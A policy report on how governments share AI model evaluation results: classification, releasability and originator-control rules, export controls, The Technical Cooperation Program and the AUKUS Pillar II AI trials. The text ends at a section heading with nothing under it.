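# Sharing AI Safety Tests Between Governments: Allied Intelligence Channels and Open International Cooperation

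## What AI institutes produce and which rules limit sharing it

Governments that test advanced AI models sometimes learn of a danger before anyone outside the developer does. Suppose a tester at a British government institute finds that an American company's unreleased model can break into a common type of office network without human help. British officials must then decide which other governments to tell. The US government has legal authority over the company, and the governments of Australia, Canada, Japan, Kenya and Brazil run networks of the same type. Warning more governments gives more defenders time to prepare, but it also makes it more likely that the details will reach an attacker and that the company, which gave the testers access voluntarily, will refuse next time.

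Officials can send such a finding through an allied channel, which a few governments that trust each other's security rules use to share restricted information or model access. Or they can use an open channel, where many governments exchange unclassified methods and results and usually publish them. Secrecy law, the company's terms and export law largely determine which channel they can use.

### The institutes and their access to models

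An AI institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, whether it is named for safety, security or standards. The United Kingdom founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Science secretary Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. In a letter to a parliamentary committee chair ten days later, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as AI help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

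The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on June 3 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its evaluations were to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Both governments had now dropped "safety" from their institutes' names and emphasized subjects on which they already kept secrets.

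The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside Britain's science department, with more than 100 technical staff. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement and standards agency, and NIST (2025) described it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI systems. Neither institute is an intelligence agency. Their most sensitive work is pre-deployment evaluation, the testing of a model before its developer releases it.

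That work depends on the developers' consent, so a developer that restricts access to its models also limits what governments can share. UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and relies on goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). Changing that would take legislation. Access is voluntary in the United States too. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 calls on developers to share certain new models with the federal government up to 30 days before other partners get them (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, 2026). Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026).

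British ministers have promised that the institute's research "will be shared with our allies", according to a statement from February 24, 2025 on Parallel Parliament (2025), a site that republishes parliamentary proceedings. "Allies" could mean NATO, or the other members of the Network, the group of ten AI institutes launched in November 2024 to work together on the science of testing. In security matters, the narrowest common meaning is the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It grew out of a 1946 US-UK agreement on intercepted communications, and the other three countries had joined by 1956. Its members have had decades to learn each other's markings and vetting procedures, but membership does not entitle a government to everything the other four hold, and someone has to approve each release.

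### Classification

US officials classify information at three levels under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Information is Confidential if a leak could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the expected damage is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave. The order was still in force in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the classification system, cited it as the source of the rules in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

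Officials may classify only information that the US government owns, controls, produces or has others produce for it. This includes CAISI's own report on a model but normally not a company's private test logs for the same model. The subject must also fit a listed category. A cyber evaluation could easily qualify, since one category covers the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure that bear on national security.

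Other clauses in the 2009 White House order favour openness. Officials must not classify basic research that has no clear relation to national security, and they must leave information unclassified if they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy. But they may classify a compilation of individually harmless items if the combination reveals something damaging. For example, a table of a model's scores on forty hacking exercises would show which kinds of target the model can already break into. An official could classify the table while leaving each score unclassified, since a single score may be of little use to anybody.

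Secrecy is supposed to end on a set date or after a set event. If officials cannot settle on an earlier date, the default is ten years, and they can set a limit of up to 25. Ten years is a very long time for a finding about an AI model, but officials can instead choose an event, such as the repair of a flaw. Challenging a decision is slow. ISOO counted more than 1,200 appeals waiting for the panel that rules on disputed secrets. Over half had gone to the panel because an agency missed a deadline.

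Britain also has three classification levels: OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. The UK's *Government Security Classifications Policy Quick Read*, last updated in August 2024, applies them to all information that the government creates or handles. A British test script therefore counts as OFFICIAL from the start, even if the institute means to post it online. Staff add the marking -SENSITIVE to OFFICIAL material that they do not intend to release and that would interest hostile actors, activists or the press.

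British and American classification levels do not match exactly. Britain has no Confidential level, and under the UK government's *International Classified Exchanges* (2020) it generally protects foreign Confidential material as it would its own SECRET papers. A document with a fairly low American marking may therefore be kept on a separate secure network in London, where colleagues who work at OFFICIAL cannot open it.

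### Releasability and originator control

A document's classification level reflects how much harm a leak could do, and a separate releasability marking shows which foreign governments may see the document. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, defined the main releasability markings in *Application of Dissemination Controls*. NOFORN bars release to any foreign government or foreign national without the originating agency's prior consent. REL TO lists the countries that may receive the information, so a document for the whole Five Eyes would name all five. DISPLAY ONLY lets officials show the material to the listed countries without leaving them a copy.

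These markings apply to intelligence, so they would suit a National Security Agency (NSA) report better than a NIST one. That difference may shrink because the June 2026 White House order on AI directs the NSA and other agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities.

The ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* requires American officials to identify a benefit to the United States before releasing intelligence abroad. Receiving information of similar value in return counts as a benefit. This favors a country with a strong testing institute over one with little to offer, even if the second country's networks are highly exposed. Officials must also expect the recipient to protect the material about as well as the United States does and not to share it further without approval.

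Nuclear secrets are subject to stricter rules. Restricted Data, the legal category for information on nuclear weapons design, can go abroad only through an agreement for cooperation under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. A test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon could therefore be harder to share than a cyber test, even with the same ally.

Originator control is the rule that recipients of secret information may not pass it on without the consent of whoever produced it. The American marking for its strict form is ORCON. The ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls* allows this marking on several kinds of classified intelligence, including cybersecurity risk and vulnerability assessments that need limited distribution. When an agency asks to forward ORCON material, the originator should normally decide within three days, or about a week if it justifies the delay, and within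 24 hours in urgent cases. Originators must also separate the substance of a report from its sources and methods, for example with a tearline, which marks off a less sensitive version of the text that can go to more readers.

American rules for sharing classified documents without the ORCON marking are looser than they used to be. Under the old "third-agency rule", an agency needed the originator's approval before passing on another agency's secrets. The 2009 order reversed this default inside the United States: a receiving agency may now forward newer documents to other cleared American bodies unless the originator has marked them otherwise (Code of Federal Regulations, *Sharing other-agency classified information*). Transfers to foreign governments still need a legal basis, presidential direction or the originator's consent (Code of Federal Regulations, *Foreign disclosure of classified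 information*, 2010).

British rules are tighter in one respect, because they extend originator control to unclassified material. UK government guidance requires the originator's prior consent before any British classified material is given to a foreign partner. It also bars British officials from publishing a foreign government's unclassified information, or passing it to a third party, unless the originator has specifically agreed. If CAISI sends UK AISI an unclassified draft with provisional scores, UK AISI cannot forward it to Japan's institute without CAISI's agreement.

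### Clearances and agreements between states

Even a properly marked document can go only to people authorised to read it. In the United States, a reader needs a favourable eligibility decision, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know. In Britain, a Security Check gives access to international material up to SECRET, and the more intrusive Developed Vetting gives access to TOP SECRET. Officials will not vet someone just because access might be useful later. Anyone who is neither British nor a national of the country that supplied the material usually also needs that country's written approval to see its Confidential or Secret papers. An institute that recruits researchers internationally may therefore be unable to show a foreign partner's result to the person best able to judge it.

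The two states must also agree on how each will protect the other's secrets. Britain does this through treaties called General Security Agreements. A typical one, with Hungary, has been in force since October 2024 and is published in the FCDO's *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2026). It matches Hungarian classification levels to British ones. The recipient may use information only for the purpose for which it was given, and may not disclose it to a third party without written approval.

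No such agreement obliges anyone to share. The Cabinet Office's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (2025) describes a treaty with Portugal as only a legal mechanism for exchanges that either side chooses to make. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, American agreements work the same way, and no full list of partner countries is available because some asked for confidentiality.

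The treaties extend well beyond the Five Eyes. Britain's 2020 list included France and Japan, both members of the Network, and the UK government (2026) has since published an agreement with Brazil. The Council of the EU (2025) noted that the European Union and Britain concluded one in 2020. In many cases, then, the law would have allowed a secret test result to be shared outside the Five Eyes, and it stayed within the group often because of a decision about trust or advantage.

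### Company confidentiality and export controls

An institute may be unable to share even unclassified information if it came from a company. Developers that give government testers access to an unreleased model generally expect them to keep its capabilities, safeguards and release date confidential, since competitors and investors would like to know them. British officials can mark such material COMMERCIAL or MARKET SENSITIVE at any classification level. US officials may not classify information to restrain competition, so trade secrets need other protection. The Trade Secrets Act provides some by making it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority.

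Whether an institute can share a finding depends heavily on its agreement with the developer. An agreement might let UK AISI send a finding only to CAISI, or might require the company's consent each time. A consent requirement gives the company much the same veto that a government has under originator control, and the veto applies even if the recipient has a security clearance.

Export control is the other limit on sharing. Governments require licences to send certain goods, software and technical knowledge to certain countries, and emailing controlled source code to a colleague abroad counts as an export. Much of what they control has never been classified. The US Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992) put export-controlled information in a separate category, "controlled unclassified information".

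US law goes further by treating the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". An American tester in Maryland may therefore need a licence to show controlled code to a visiting Japanese researcher. The rule generally exempts permanent residents of the United States. Information that is already public mostly falls outside the American export regulations, which gives institutes a practical reason to publish their tools. Licence requirements depend on the item, the destination and the person, and governments can change them quickly, as the US government did in June 2026 with an export order on two models from the developer Anthropic.

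### A cyber evaluation, part by part

A cyber evaluation measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. An evaluation has at least eight parts, and the rules for sharing them differ. The table applies these rules to an invented case, a British test of an unreleased American model. The terms of a real agreement could change any row.

| Part of the evaluation | Main limits | Who could block sharing | Likely widest audience |
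|---|---|---|---|
| Method: what the test measures and what counts as success | Usually none, unless it reveals a government's specific worries | The institute | The public |
| Software tools that run the test and record it | Few once public; export control on some attack software | The institute; export authorities | The public |
| Test tasks: the practice systems the model attacks | Need to keep answers out of training data; classification if a task copies a real system | The institute, or whoever supplied the task | Partner institutes |
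| Access to the model | Developer's terms; export control | The developer; the US government | Governments the developer accepts and Washington permits |
| Transcripts: the full record of what the model did | Developer's terms; classification if they contain usable attacks | The developer; the classifying government | The developer and perhaps a few close allies |
| Scores | Developer's terms before release; classification of detailed compilations | The developer; the classifying government | The public, in summary and after release |
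| Vulnerabilities found | Secrecy until repair; possible classification | The government that holds them; whoever must fix the flaw | Whoever must fix it, then allies, then the public |
| Conclusions | Whatever limits apply to the details they contain | The institute and its sources | Anyone from a few cleared officials to the public |

The tools are the easiest part to share. Several other national institutes already use Inspect, UK AISI's open-source framework for running evaluations, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. A government needs no clearance or treaty to install it. Test tasks are harder to share, though national security has little to do with it. Once tasks are on the internet, they can end up in developers' training data, and a later model may then score well because it was trained on the answers.

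Transcripts are probably the hardest to share. One long record can hold the private test task, the model's unreleased abilities, the weak points of its safeguards and a working attack on real software, and each of those may have a different owner. Editing the record helps, but it makes it harder for readers to check whether the model did what the testers say.

"Vulnerability" can mean a flaw in the model's safeguards that the developer has to fix, such as a way to make the model answer a dangerous request. It can also mean a flaw in another company's software that the model discovered during the test. Telling a second government about an unrepaired software flaw helps that government protect itself but also gives it a possible means of attack. Sharing the number of flaws is much less risky than sharing their details.

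Conclusions are the most flexible part, because officials can write the same finding at several levels of detail. In the case at the start, London could give the developer the full record and tell its closest allies which type of network is at risk, if the company's terms allow it. It could send many more governments a short warning that AI-assisted break-ins are becoming easier and that certain defences need attention. Those governments would have to take the warning largely on trust. Without the transcripts or the model, an institute in Nairobi cannot repeat the test or tell a careful finding from an exaggerated one.

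Open-weight models ease that problem because anyone can download their trained parameters. The AI Security Institute reported that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber performance of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Any institute with enough computing power could test the open models in that comparison itself.

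## The Technical Cooperation Program: defence science shared among five countries

The Five Eyes countries have shared defence research for almost seventy years through The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP). The program covers laboratory work and is separate from their exchange of intelligence. Its members have published much of their rulebook and have tested AI and autonomous vehicles together, so TTCP is a working example of how a few governments can share sensitive test results.

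### From a two-country declaration to five members

On October 25, 1957, President Dwight Eisenhower and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan ended three days of talks with a joint statement, the *Declaration of Common Purpose* (American Presidency Project, 1957). They called national self-sufficiency in defence "out of date" and agreed that their countries would pool resources and share tasks. Canada joined immediately, and the three governments put nuclear and non-nuclear research under separate subcommittees. The non-nuclear subcommittee became The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP).

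Australia joined the program in 1965 and New Zealand in 1969, according to its handbook for members (The Technical Cooperation Program, 2009). The New Zealand Defence Force (2025) confirmed the 1969 date in reply to a freedom-of-information request. No other country has joined since.

The partnership grew from eight groups of specialists in 1958 to 17 in 1971, and those 17 oversaw a hundred smaller panels and working groups. The members decided that some of this work had little value and cut it back in 1972. Until October 1995, they had no formal agreement beyond the declaration and the exchange of notes that followed it. They then signed a memorandum of understanding, after American lawyers concluded that all US defence arrangements needed one.

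The members now often call the partnership Five Eyes science and technology. *Five Eyes science and technology*, from Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, puts the number of scientists involved at more than 2,000. The 2009 handbook explains the rules in detail, but the members have since signed a new memorandum, TTCP II, so some details may have changed.

### How the members divide the work

Five officials called Principals, one from each country, run TTCP. They are senior defence scientists, such as the chief scientific adviser at Britain's Ministry of Defence. They have no permanent head, meet once a year and make nearly all joint decisions unanimously. Their deputies in Washington handle daily business.

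Below them are groups, 11 as of 2009, that each cover a broad field such as sensors or maritime systems. Each group sets up technical panels, which are standing bodies, and action groups, which pursue one objective. Scientists in the national laboratories do most of the research.

In the most common form of cooperation, a panel compares the five national programmes and looks for a problem that several countries share. Scientists from those countries may split up the problem, or bring their equipment to one country's test range, and then exchange results. Each country pays for its own part. Reade, the Australian brigadier who chairs the military medicine panel, explained in a 2026 presentation, *The Military Medicine Panel (TP 22)*, that the panel can endorse a project but cannot fund research, staff or travel.

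This work is done on a "best efforts" basis, so a country can drop out. If that would ruin the project, or if the countries need to transfer money, they sign a binding Project Arrangement, which typically takes nine to 18 months. Lending equipment, which may include software, needs separate paperwork that takes the United States three to six months.

Members must exchange information of roughly equal value, but they judge the balance across the whole of TTCP and over a reasonable period. New Zealand could therefore share the results of a medical trial in return for American radar research.

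### What a member may do with another member's results

The handbook ties each country's rights to where the information came from and who helped to produce it.

| Type of information | Members who receive it | What they may do with it | Who must agree before it leaves the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing research passed on in a simple exchange | All five, at the supplier's discretion | Read and evaluate it | The supplier |
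| Existing research supplied for a joint activity | Countries in the activity | Use it for that activity, and use the results for defence | The supplier |
| New results from one country's share of the work | Countries in the activity | Use them for defence | The country that produced them |
| New results produced jointly | Countries in the activity | Use them for defence | Every country in the activity |
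| Official TTCP publications | Normally all five | Use them for defence, unless the marking is stricter | All five |

Suppose Canadian and Australian scientists test a sensor together. Each country's team leader first gets security clearance for any classified material that the team will disclose. Members normally exchange information classified up to SECRET, or up to TOP SECRET if the supplying country agrees. The scientists then write a report and print one of a few fixed statements on its cover. The standard statement lets the five governments and their defence contractors use the contents for national defence. A stricter one, for commercially valuable information, lets governments only evaluate the contents.

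If the two countries want to keep the report from the other three, their representatives must both agree and mark it "Eyes Only" for the countries named. The handbook discourages this. Unclassified reports go on a password-protected website, and Secret ones can be sent over an email system that links the five countries' classified networks.

A member may not pass the information to an outsider without written permission. It also needs another member's written agreement to use that member's information to make products for sale outside the five countries. Both rules are forms of originator control, except that every contributing country has a veto over joint work.

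### Joint trials of autonomy and AI

TTCP has run "strategic challenges" on autonomy and on AI, in which scientists from all five countries bring their systems to one place and test them together. The autonomy series ended with its fifth trial in November 2018 at Jervis Bay, Australia, according to Defence Connect, a defence news site. That trial was part of a larger Australian exercise where companies also showed their products.

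More than 100 scientists from eight laboratories worked on AIM, a control system that lets one person direct many uncrewed vehicles in the air, on land and at sea. *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2019) reports that the system combined 22 components from 14 organisations, with at least one from each country. The team ran six live trials, in which an experienced operator dealt with smuggling, threats to a military unit and an attack on a base. Seven military experts from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States watched and rated the system. The experts then operated it themselves in seven simulated trials, each lasting an hour and containing 35 tasks.

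One operator managed 17 vehicles at once, six of them real. Operators completed more than 92% of the mission on average, took about 100 seconds to respond to an intruder, and answered commanders' questions with over 95% accuracy. Six of the seven experts thought AIM could reduce the number of people needed, but the published results include no comparison with operators who worked without it. The experts' trust in the system varied, which Pongracic and colleagues attributed to its immaturity or the experts' limited understanding of it.

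The testing method is probably more useful to AI institutes than the scores. Laboratories in five countries connected their own software to one system, agreed on what to measure and recorded the results with a shared tool. Institutes could do the same with test tasks written in different countries if they all had access to the same model.

The AI Strategic Challenge followed at Jervis Bay in 2023. More than 150 defence scientists took part, according to *AI technology rises to the challenge* (2024), published by Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. They ran experiments in five areas, including recognising objects with equipment in the field, keeping soldiers aware of their surroundings, and adversarial AI, the study of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. Chris Shanahan, who directed the experiments, said the aim was to put AI under stress in realistic missions and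 find its strengths and weaknesses.

AI institutes have much the same aim, although they mostly test general-purpose models rather than military equipment. The Australian agency's account includes no scores, so outsiders cannot tell which systems failed or why.

### Publication and partners outside the five

The members can publish a TTCP report openly if every country that contributed to it agrees. For example, they widely distribute GUIDEx, a guide to designing defence experiments, because it is valuable to other researchers. The 2018 autonomy results are also public.

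The medical panel has perhaps the clearest record of openness. Australian researchers began work on frozen blood platelets in 2012, published a successful pilot trial in 2019 and gave their protocol to New Zealand and the United States under the TTCP memorandum. Each country then ran its own large trial with a similar design. By 2026 all three had finished enrolling patients and the Australian results had been published.

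In a second project, researchers tested whether bleeding patients benefit from early treatment to help their blood clot. Two trials, with 1,604 and 217 patients, found no effect on transfusions or on deaths within 28 days. The researchers published both in medical journals, and the panel concluded that military doctors should stop giving the treatment routinely. But most large medical trials have to take place in civilian hospitals, where publication is normal, so TTCP's weapons research is probably much less open.

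TTCP is also more open about its rules than some similar arrangements. In its reply to the 2025 request, the New Zealand Defence Force pointed to the TTCP memorandum online but withheld the details of four other technology-sharing agreements on security grounds.

Partners from outside the five face more obstacles. A non-member government can attend workshops and exchange information once it has signed a confidentiality arrangement. Joint research requires a separate agreement, because the members treat it as outside TTCP. A private company from a non-member country needs approval from all five Principals before it can see TTCP information, even if only two members are working on the project.

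Examples of outside partners are hard to find. Reade listed a NATO medical panel, but only as a potential collaborator. A similar body for AI testing would probably also stay small and leave out Japan, France and Kenya, which all have institutes in the Network.

### What would carry over to AI evaluation

*Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) examined how the United States could modernise defence science partnerships for work on AI. AI institutes could copy several parts of TTCP fairly easily. A standing panel on cyber evaluation could agree in advance how to score a partly successful break-in, so that British and Canadian results were comparable. With common markings, a tester in London could tell from the cover of an American draft whether colleagues in Canberra may read it. Institutes could also share a protocol and each run the test themselves, as in the platelet trials.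 This would work best for models that are already public.

Ownership is harder to deal with. TTCP members mostly share research that their governments carried out or paid for. Under the TTCP handbook, a ministry that hires a company for TTCP work should negotiate for the right to share the results with the other members, even if this means demanding more than a normal contract would give it. The ministry can insist because it is the customer, but an AI institute usually has no such leverage over a developer that voluntarily lends it a model.

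Under TTCP's rules, a country may bring existing information into a joint activity only if it can do so without becoming liable to whoever holds the commercial rights. So even if all five governments agreed to share a test report, they would still need the developer's permission for any parts that contained company secrets.

The medical panel has a similar problem with hospital records, which privacy laws protect. The five countries want to compare data on how they treat injured patients. They plan to agree on a common format, leave the records with each country's custodian, and let partners extract data once they have met the custodian's conditions. AI institutes could treat transcripts the same way. The institute that ran the test would keep the full record and show partners the extracts that the developer had approved. A developer might accept this more readily than having copies sent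 to four more governments.

Fair exchange would also be harder in a partnership that dealt only with AI. Within TTCP, a country with little to offer on one subject can make up for it on another. New Zealand, for example, has no leading AI developer, so it would have few test results to trade for American ones, although it could contribute test tasks or skilled staff.

TTCP's formal procedures are too slow for pre-deployment evaluation. Setting up a Project Arrangement would take far longer than the 30 days or less of early access that the White House sought in its June 2026 order. The institutes would need to sign their agreements before a model arrived, or rely on informal exchanges that a government could stop at any time.

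The standard TTCP marking would also keep results from many of the people who need them. It limits use to the five governments and their defence contractors, and any wider disclosure requires written consent from all five. If a test showed that a model could break into hospital networks, British officials would need that consent before passing the report to a hospital.

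## AUKUS Pillar II: joint AI trials and relaxed export rules

Three of the five TTCP countries, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, have tried to go further than shared research. They announced a security partnership called AUKUS on September 15, 2021. Under Pillar I, Australia is to receive nuclear-powered submarines, and under Pillar II the three governments develop other advanced military technology together, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2026).

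Pillar II aims to get shared technology into the three armed forces quickly, a more practical goal than TTCP's. Autonomous systems are one of its six priority areas. The UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023) gave three reasons for exchanging AI models and the data behind them: each military would have access to the best AI, the countries would duplicate less work, and their equipment would work together.

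### The first trial, April 2023

More than 70 military staff, civilian officials and contractors took part in the first AI trial, at Upavon airfield in southern England. They flew a group of drones that had to detect and track military vehicles in real time. The vehicles included a British tank, a self-propelled gun and an armoured vehicle from the former Eastern Bloc.

Scientists from the three countries jointly developed the recognition models, tested them and ran them on different countries' drones. When the mission changed, they added new types of target and retrained the models while the drones were in the air. The teams then shared the updated models with each other. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) called both the retraining in flight and the exchange of models world firsts.

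The two governments' announcements contain no detection rates or counts of false alarms. They show that a model could move from one country's system to another's, but not how well it worked there. Retraining a model to recognize a new target also changes it, so some earlier test results may no longer apply, and a partner that receives the new version needs to know which ones still do.

### Later trials of resilient and autonomous AI

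The next trial, TORVICE, took place in South Australia in late 2023 and was closer to the work of an AI institute. Unarmed American and British robotic ground vehicles carried out missions such as scouting a route, while Australian scientists tried to disrupt them. The attacks used electronic warfare, lasers and interference with satellite navigation, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024).

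Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon official responsible for trusted AI, said the teams also did "rigorous red teaming", meaning they attacked their own AI systems to find weaknesses. One country's testers were therefore looking for flaws in two allies' equipment. *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration*, a British government account from February 2024, said the results would make the systems more resilient. It did not say which attacks had succeeded, and governments have reason to keep that secret.

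In December 2023, the three defence ministers said they would bring this "resilient and autonomous" AI into their national programmes during 2024. The next major trial was part of Project Convergence, an American-led exercise in early 2024. Several drones from each country flew in the same airspace, and a joint team retrained their AI and loaded it onto the aircraft. *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*, published by the British government that August, described a system that lets a human operator find and destroy targets on the ground. The Australian Department of Defence (2024) said the strikes were simulated.

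Sablon said the coalition was stronger because it no longer trained its systems only on American operational data. This benefit is plausible, because a model trained only on one army's images may do badly in another country's terrain. The British account reported "significant improvements" since the first trial but gave no measurements.

The partners then worked on controlling each other's uncrewed systems. In October 2024, operators in the United States directed systems near Jervis Bay in Australia, while operators at Jervis Bay directed systems off the American coast. At an exercise in Queensland in July 2025, forces from the three countries used AI on air, land and sea vehicles to detect and delay a mock amphibious landing.

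At the same exercise, an Australian patrol aircraft ran jointly developed algorithms that analysed underwater sound from all three countries' sensors. The Australian Department of Defence said the algorithms let crews find submarines faster than human operators could alone, but did not say how much faster. This is one of the few public statements about how any of the AI performed.

In March 2026, soldiers and scientists returned to Salisbury Plain for three weeks to test drone swarms. They launched up to six drones at a time, up from two in earlier trials. The drones divided up an area, searched it and sent back pictures, and the teams improved the AI by repeatedly confirming what it had found. Hing-Wah Kwok, an Australian defence scientist, told the Australian Department of Defence (2026) that common standards let the partners retrain models in the field and exchange them quickly.

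According to the British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026), a British swarm sent what it found to a British server, which immediately passed it to American and Australian servers. The three countries also shared training images and worked out common rules on what a swarm may do without human approval.

### The obstacle of US arms export rules

American law treated much of this cooperation as arms exports. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) require a licence or an exemption before a company sends a "defence article" abroad, a term that covers technical data as well as weapons. An Australian firm that wants to pass American data to a British partner also needs authorisation, because US controls still apply after the data leaves the United States.

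Before the new AUKUS exemption, treaties that took effect in 2012 and 2013 already let approved British and Australian organisations receive certain items without a licence. But the treaties left out many sensitive technologies, and they covered even less after the US government moved some items to a different set of export controls. Another exemption covers work under formal research agreements between the Pentagon and foreign governments. The first AI trials took place more than a year before the AUKUS exemption, so they probably relied on the research exemption or on individual licences. One-off permission can be enough for a trial between government laboratories, but it works poorly for routine exchanges among hundreds of companies.

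In a defence law of December 2023, Congress directed the president to exempt Australia and Britain from most licensing of commercial arms exports once their own export controls were comparable to American ones. Australia amended its law in 2024 to meet that test. On August 15, 2024, the State Department told Congress that both countries qualified, and the exemption took effect on September 1, almost three years after the AUKUS announcement.

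Canada had gone through a similar process earlier. In 1999, the United States cut back a long-standing export exemption for Canada after unauthorised exports and re-exports of American equipment. It widened the exemption again in 2001, after Canada tightened its controls. In both cases, the United States relaxed its export rules for allies only after they agreed to guard the technology more strictly against everyone else.

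### How the 2024 exemption works

*Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation*, in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), contains the conditions as of June 2026.

| Condition | What it requires | What still needs another authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The transfer is to or within Australia, the UK or the US | Most transfers elsewhere |
| People | Sender and recipient are registered US exporters, national government bodies or Authorised Users | Transfers to unlisted foreign companies and universities |
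| Technology | The item is not on the Excluded Technology List | Anything on the list |
| Value and manufacture | The transfer is below set values and does not involve making major military equipment abroad | The largest sales and some production deals |
| Marking | The exporter includes a statement that limits onward transfers | Transfers to a fourth country |

An Authorised User is a British or Australian organisation that both its own government and the United States have accepted. It applies through its own government, signs compliance terms and goes through vetting. The State Department then adds it to an online list, which exporters must check before each transfer. National ministries qualify without being on the list, but local and state authorities do not.

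The exemption removes only the need for a licence. It covers classified transfers, but the people who handle them still need clearances and approved storage. The original rule, the US Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024), also lets British and Australian citizens with a second nationality receive classified items without a separate licence if they work for an approved body and have a clearance at SECRET or above. Without this provision, their second nationality could have caused the same kind of difficulty as the deemed export rule.

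### What the list of excluded technologies holds back

The Excluded Technology List covers technology that the US government still reviews case by case. It includes many missile components, nuclear weapons technology, parts specific to the F-22 fighter, classified systems for attacking satellites, and much of the design knowledge for crewed submarines. For several other weapons, the list covers the knowledge needed to make them but not the weapons themselves.

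The State Department relaxed the list in ways that helped work on AI and autonomy. Its May 2024 draft specifically excluded source code, a program's human-readable instructions, but the department removed that exclusion before the exemption took effect. It also took drone flight-control systems out of the missile exclusion and stopped excluding manufacturing knowledge for classified uncrewed vessels. American and British engineers could now exchange the code for a drone's navigation system without a licence, unless another item on the list covered it.

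However, after consulting the Pentagon, the State Department added certain classified electronic systems related to intelligence to the list, because some of them incorporate National Security Agency data. It wanted to decide case by case how sensitive this technology was and who could receive it. Classified cryptographic equipment also remained on the list. A cyber evaluation that used similar intelligence data would probably face the same caution, even between these three governments.

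### Evidence of the exemption's effect

By the end of 2025, more than 700 British and Australian organisations had become Authorised Users. The final rule, the US Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), also reported on a sample of licence requests for the two countries. About 18% concerned technology on the excluded list, which the exemption does not cover. Officials processed those requests in an average of 16.6 days, within the legal targets of 30 days for government programmes and 45 days for other requests.

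These figures suggest that the system became easier to use, but they don't measure how much technology moved without a licence. The excluded list does not explain the other 82% of requests. Some of those exporters may have failed another condition, and some may have preferred a licence, which they are free to request.

Officials evidently thought companies were applying for licences partly out of habit. American and Australian ministers called for greater use of exemptions in December 2025, and senior officials exchanged letters about it in February 2026. The Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment to support projects under AUKUS [and GWEO]* (2026), written jointly with the Pentagon, told companies to use exemptions where possible "rather than defaulting to licence applications". A company that wrongly relies on an exemption can break arms export law,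 so its lawyers may well prefer a licence.

The exemption also does not cover equipment that the US government sells directly to other governments. A State Department official testified in 2023 that such sales made up the "vast majority" of US-Australian defence trade. In January 2026, the department told the Congressional Research Service (2026) that it was not changing its process for such sales to Australia or Britain.

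The final rule added one useful provision, a separate exemption for moving equipment to support the three countries' forces, including when they are deployed elsewhere. But the law firm DLA Piper (2026) noted that the rule did not shorten the excluded list. One commenter had warned that the list's entry on submarine and other naval technology would disrupt both pillars of AUKUS. The State Department replied that it still needed to review such transfers to protect critical technologies, and that exporters could use the faster licensing process.

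### The debate on admitting more partners

In April 2024, the three defence ministers said they were considering work with Japan under Pillar II. That September, the three leaders said they were also consulting Canada, New Zealand and South Korea. More partners would bring more engineers, test sites and data. Canada and New Zealand already share defence research with the AUKUS countries through TTCP, so including them would also avoid splitting an established group.

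A country can contribute to AUKUS without becoming a full partner, as Japan has done so far. In July 2025, Japan joined the three AUKUS countries in an experiment that used underwater sound signals to direct a large uncrewed submarine. The Australian Department of Defence described the participants as "AUKUS partners and Japan".

Export law makes fuller membership difficult. In December 2025, the State Department declined requests from companies and other commenters to add Canada to the exemption, or to create a general licence for sending unclassified equipment on to NATO and Five Eyes countries. It said Congress had written the exemption for Australia and Britain only, and that faster licensing was not intended for re-exports to other countries. Canada kept its own exemption, which covers only certain unclassified items.

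A fourth country could therefore join a trial and still be unable to receive the American code the other participants were using. Organisers would have to get separate approval or build the trial around technology that all participants could see. The second option is probably quicker but might leave out the most useful technology.

### Slow delivery and the governments' replies

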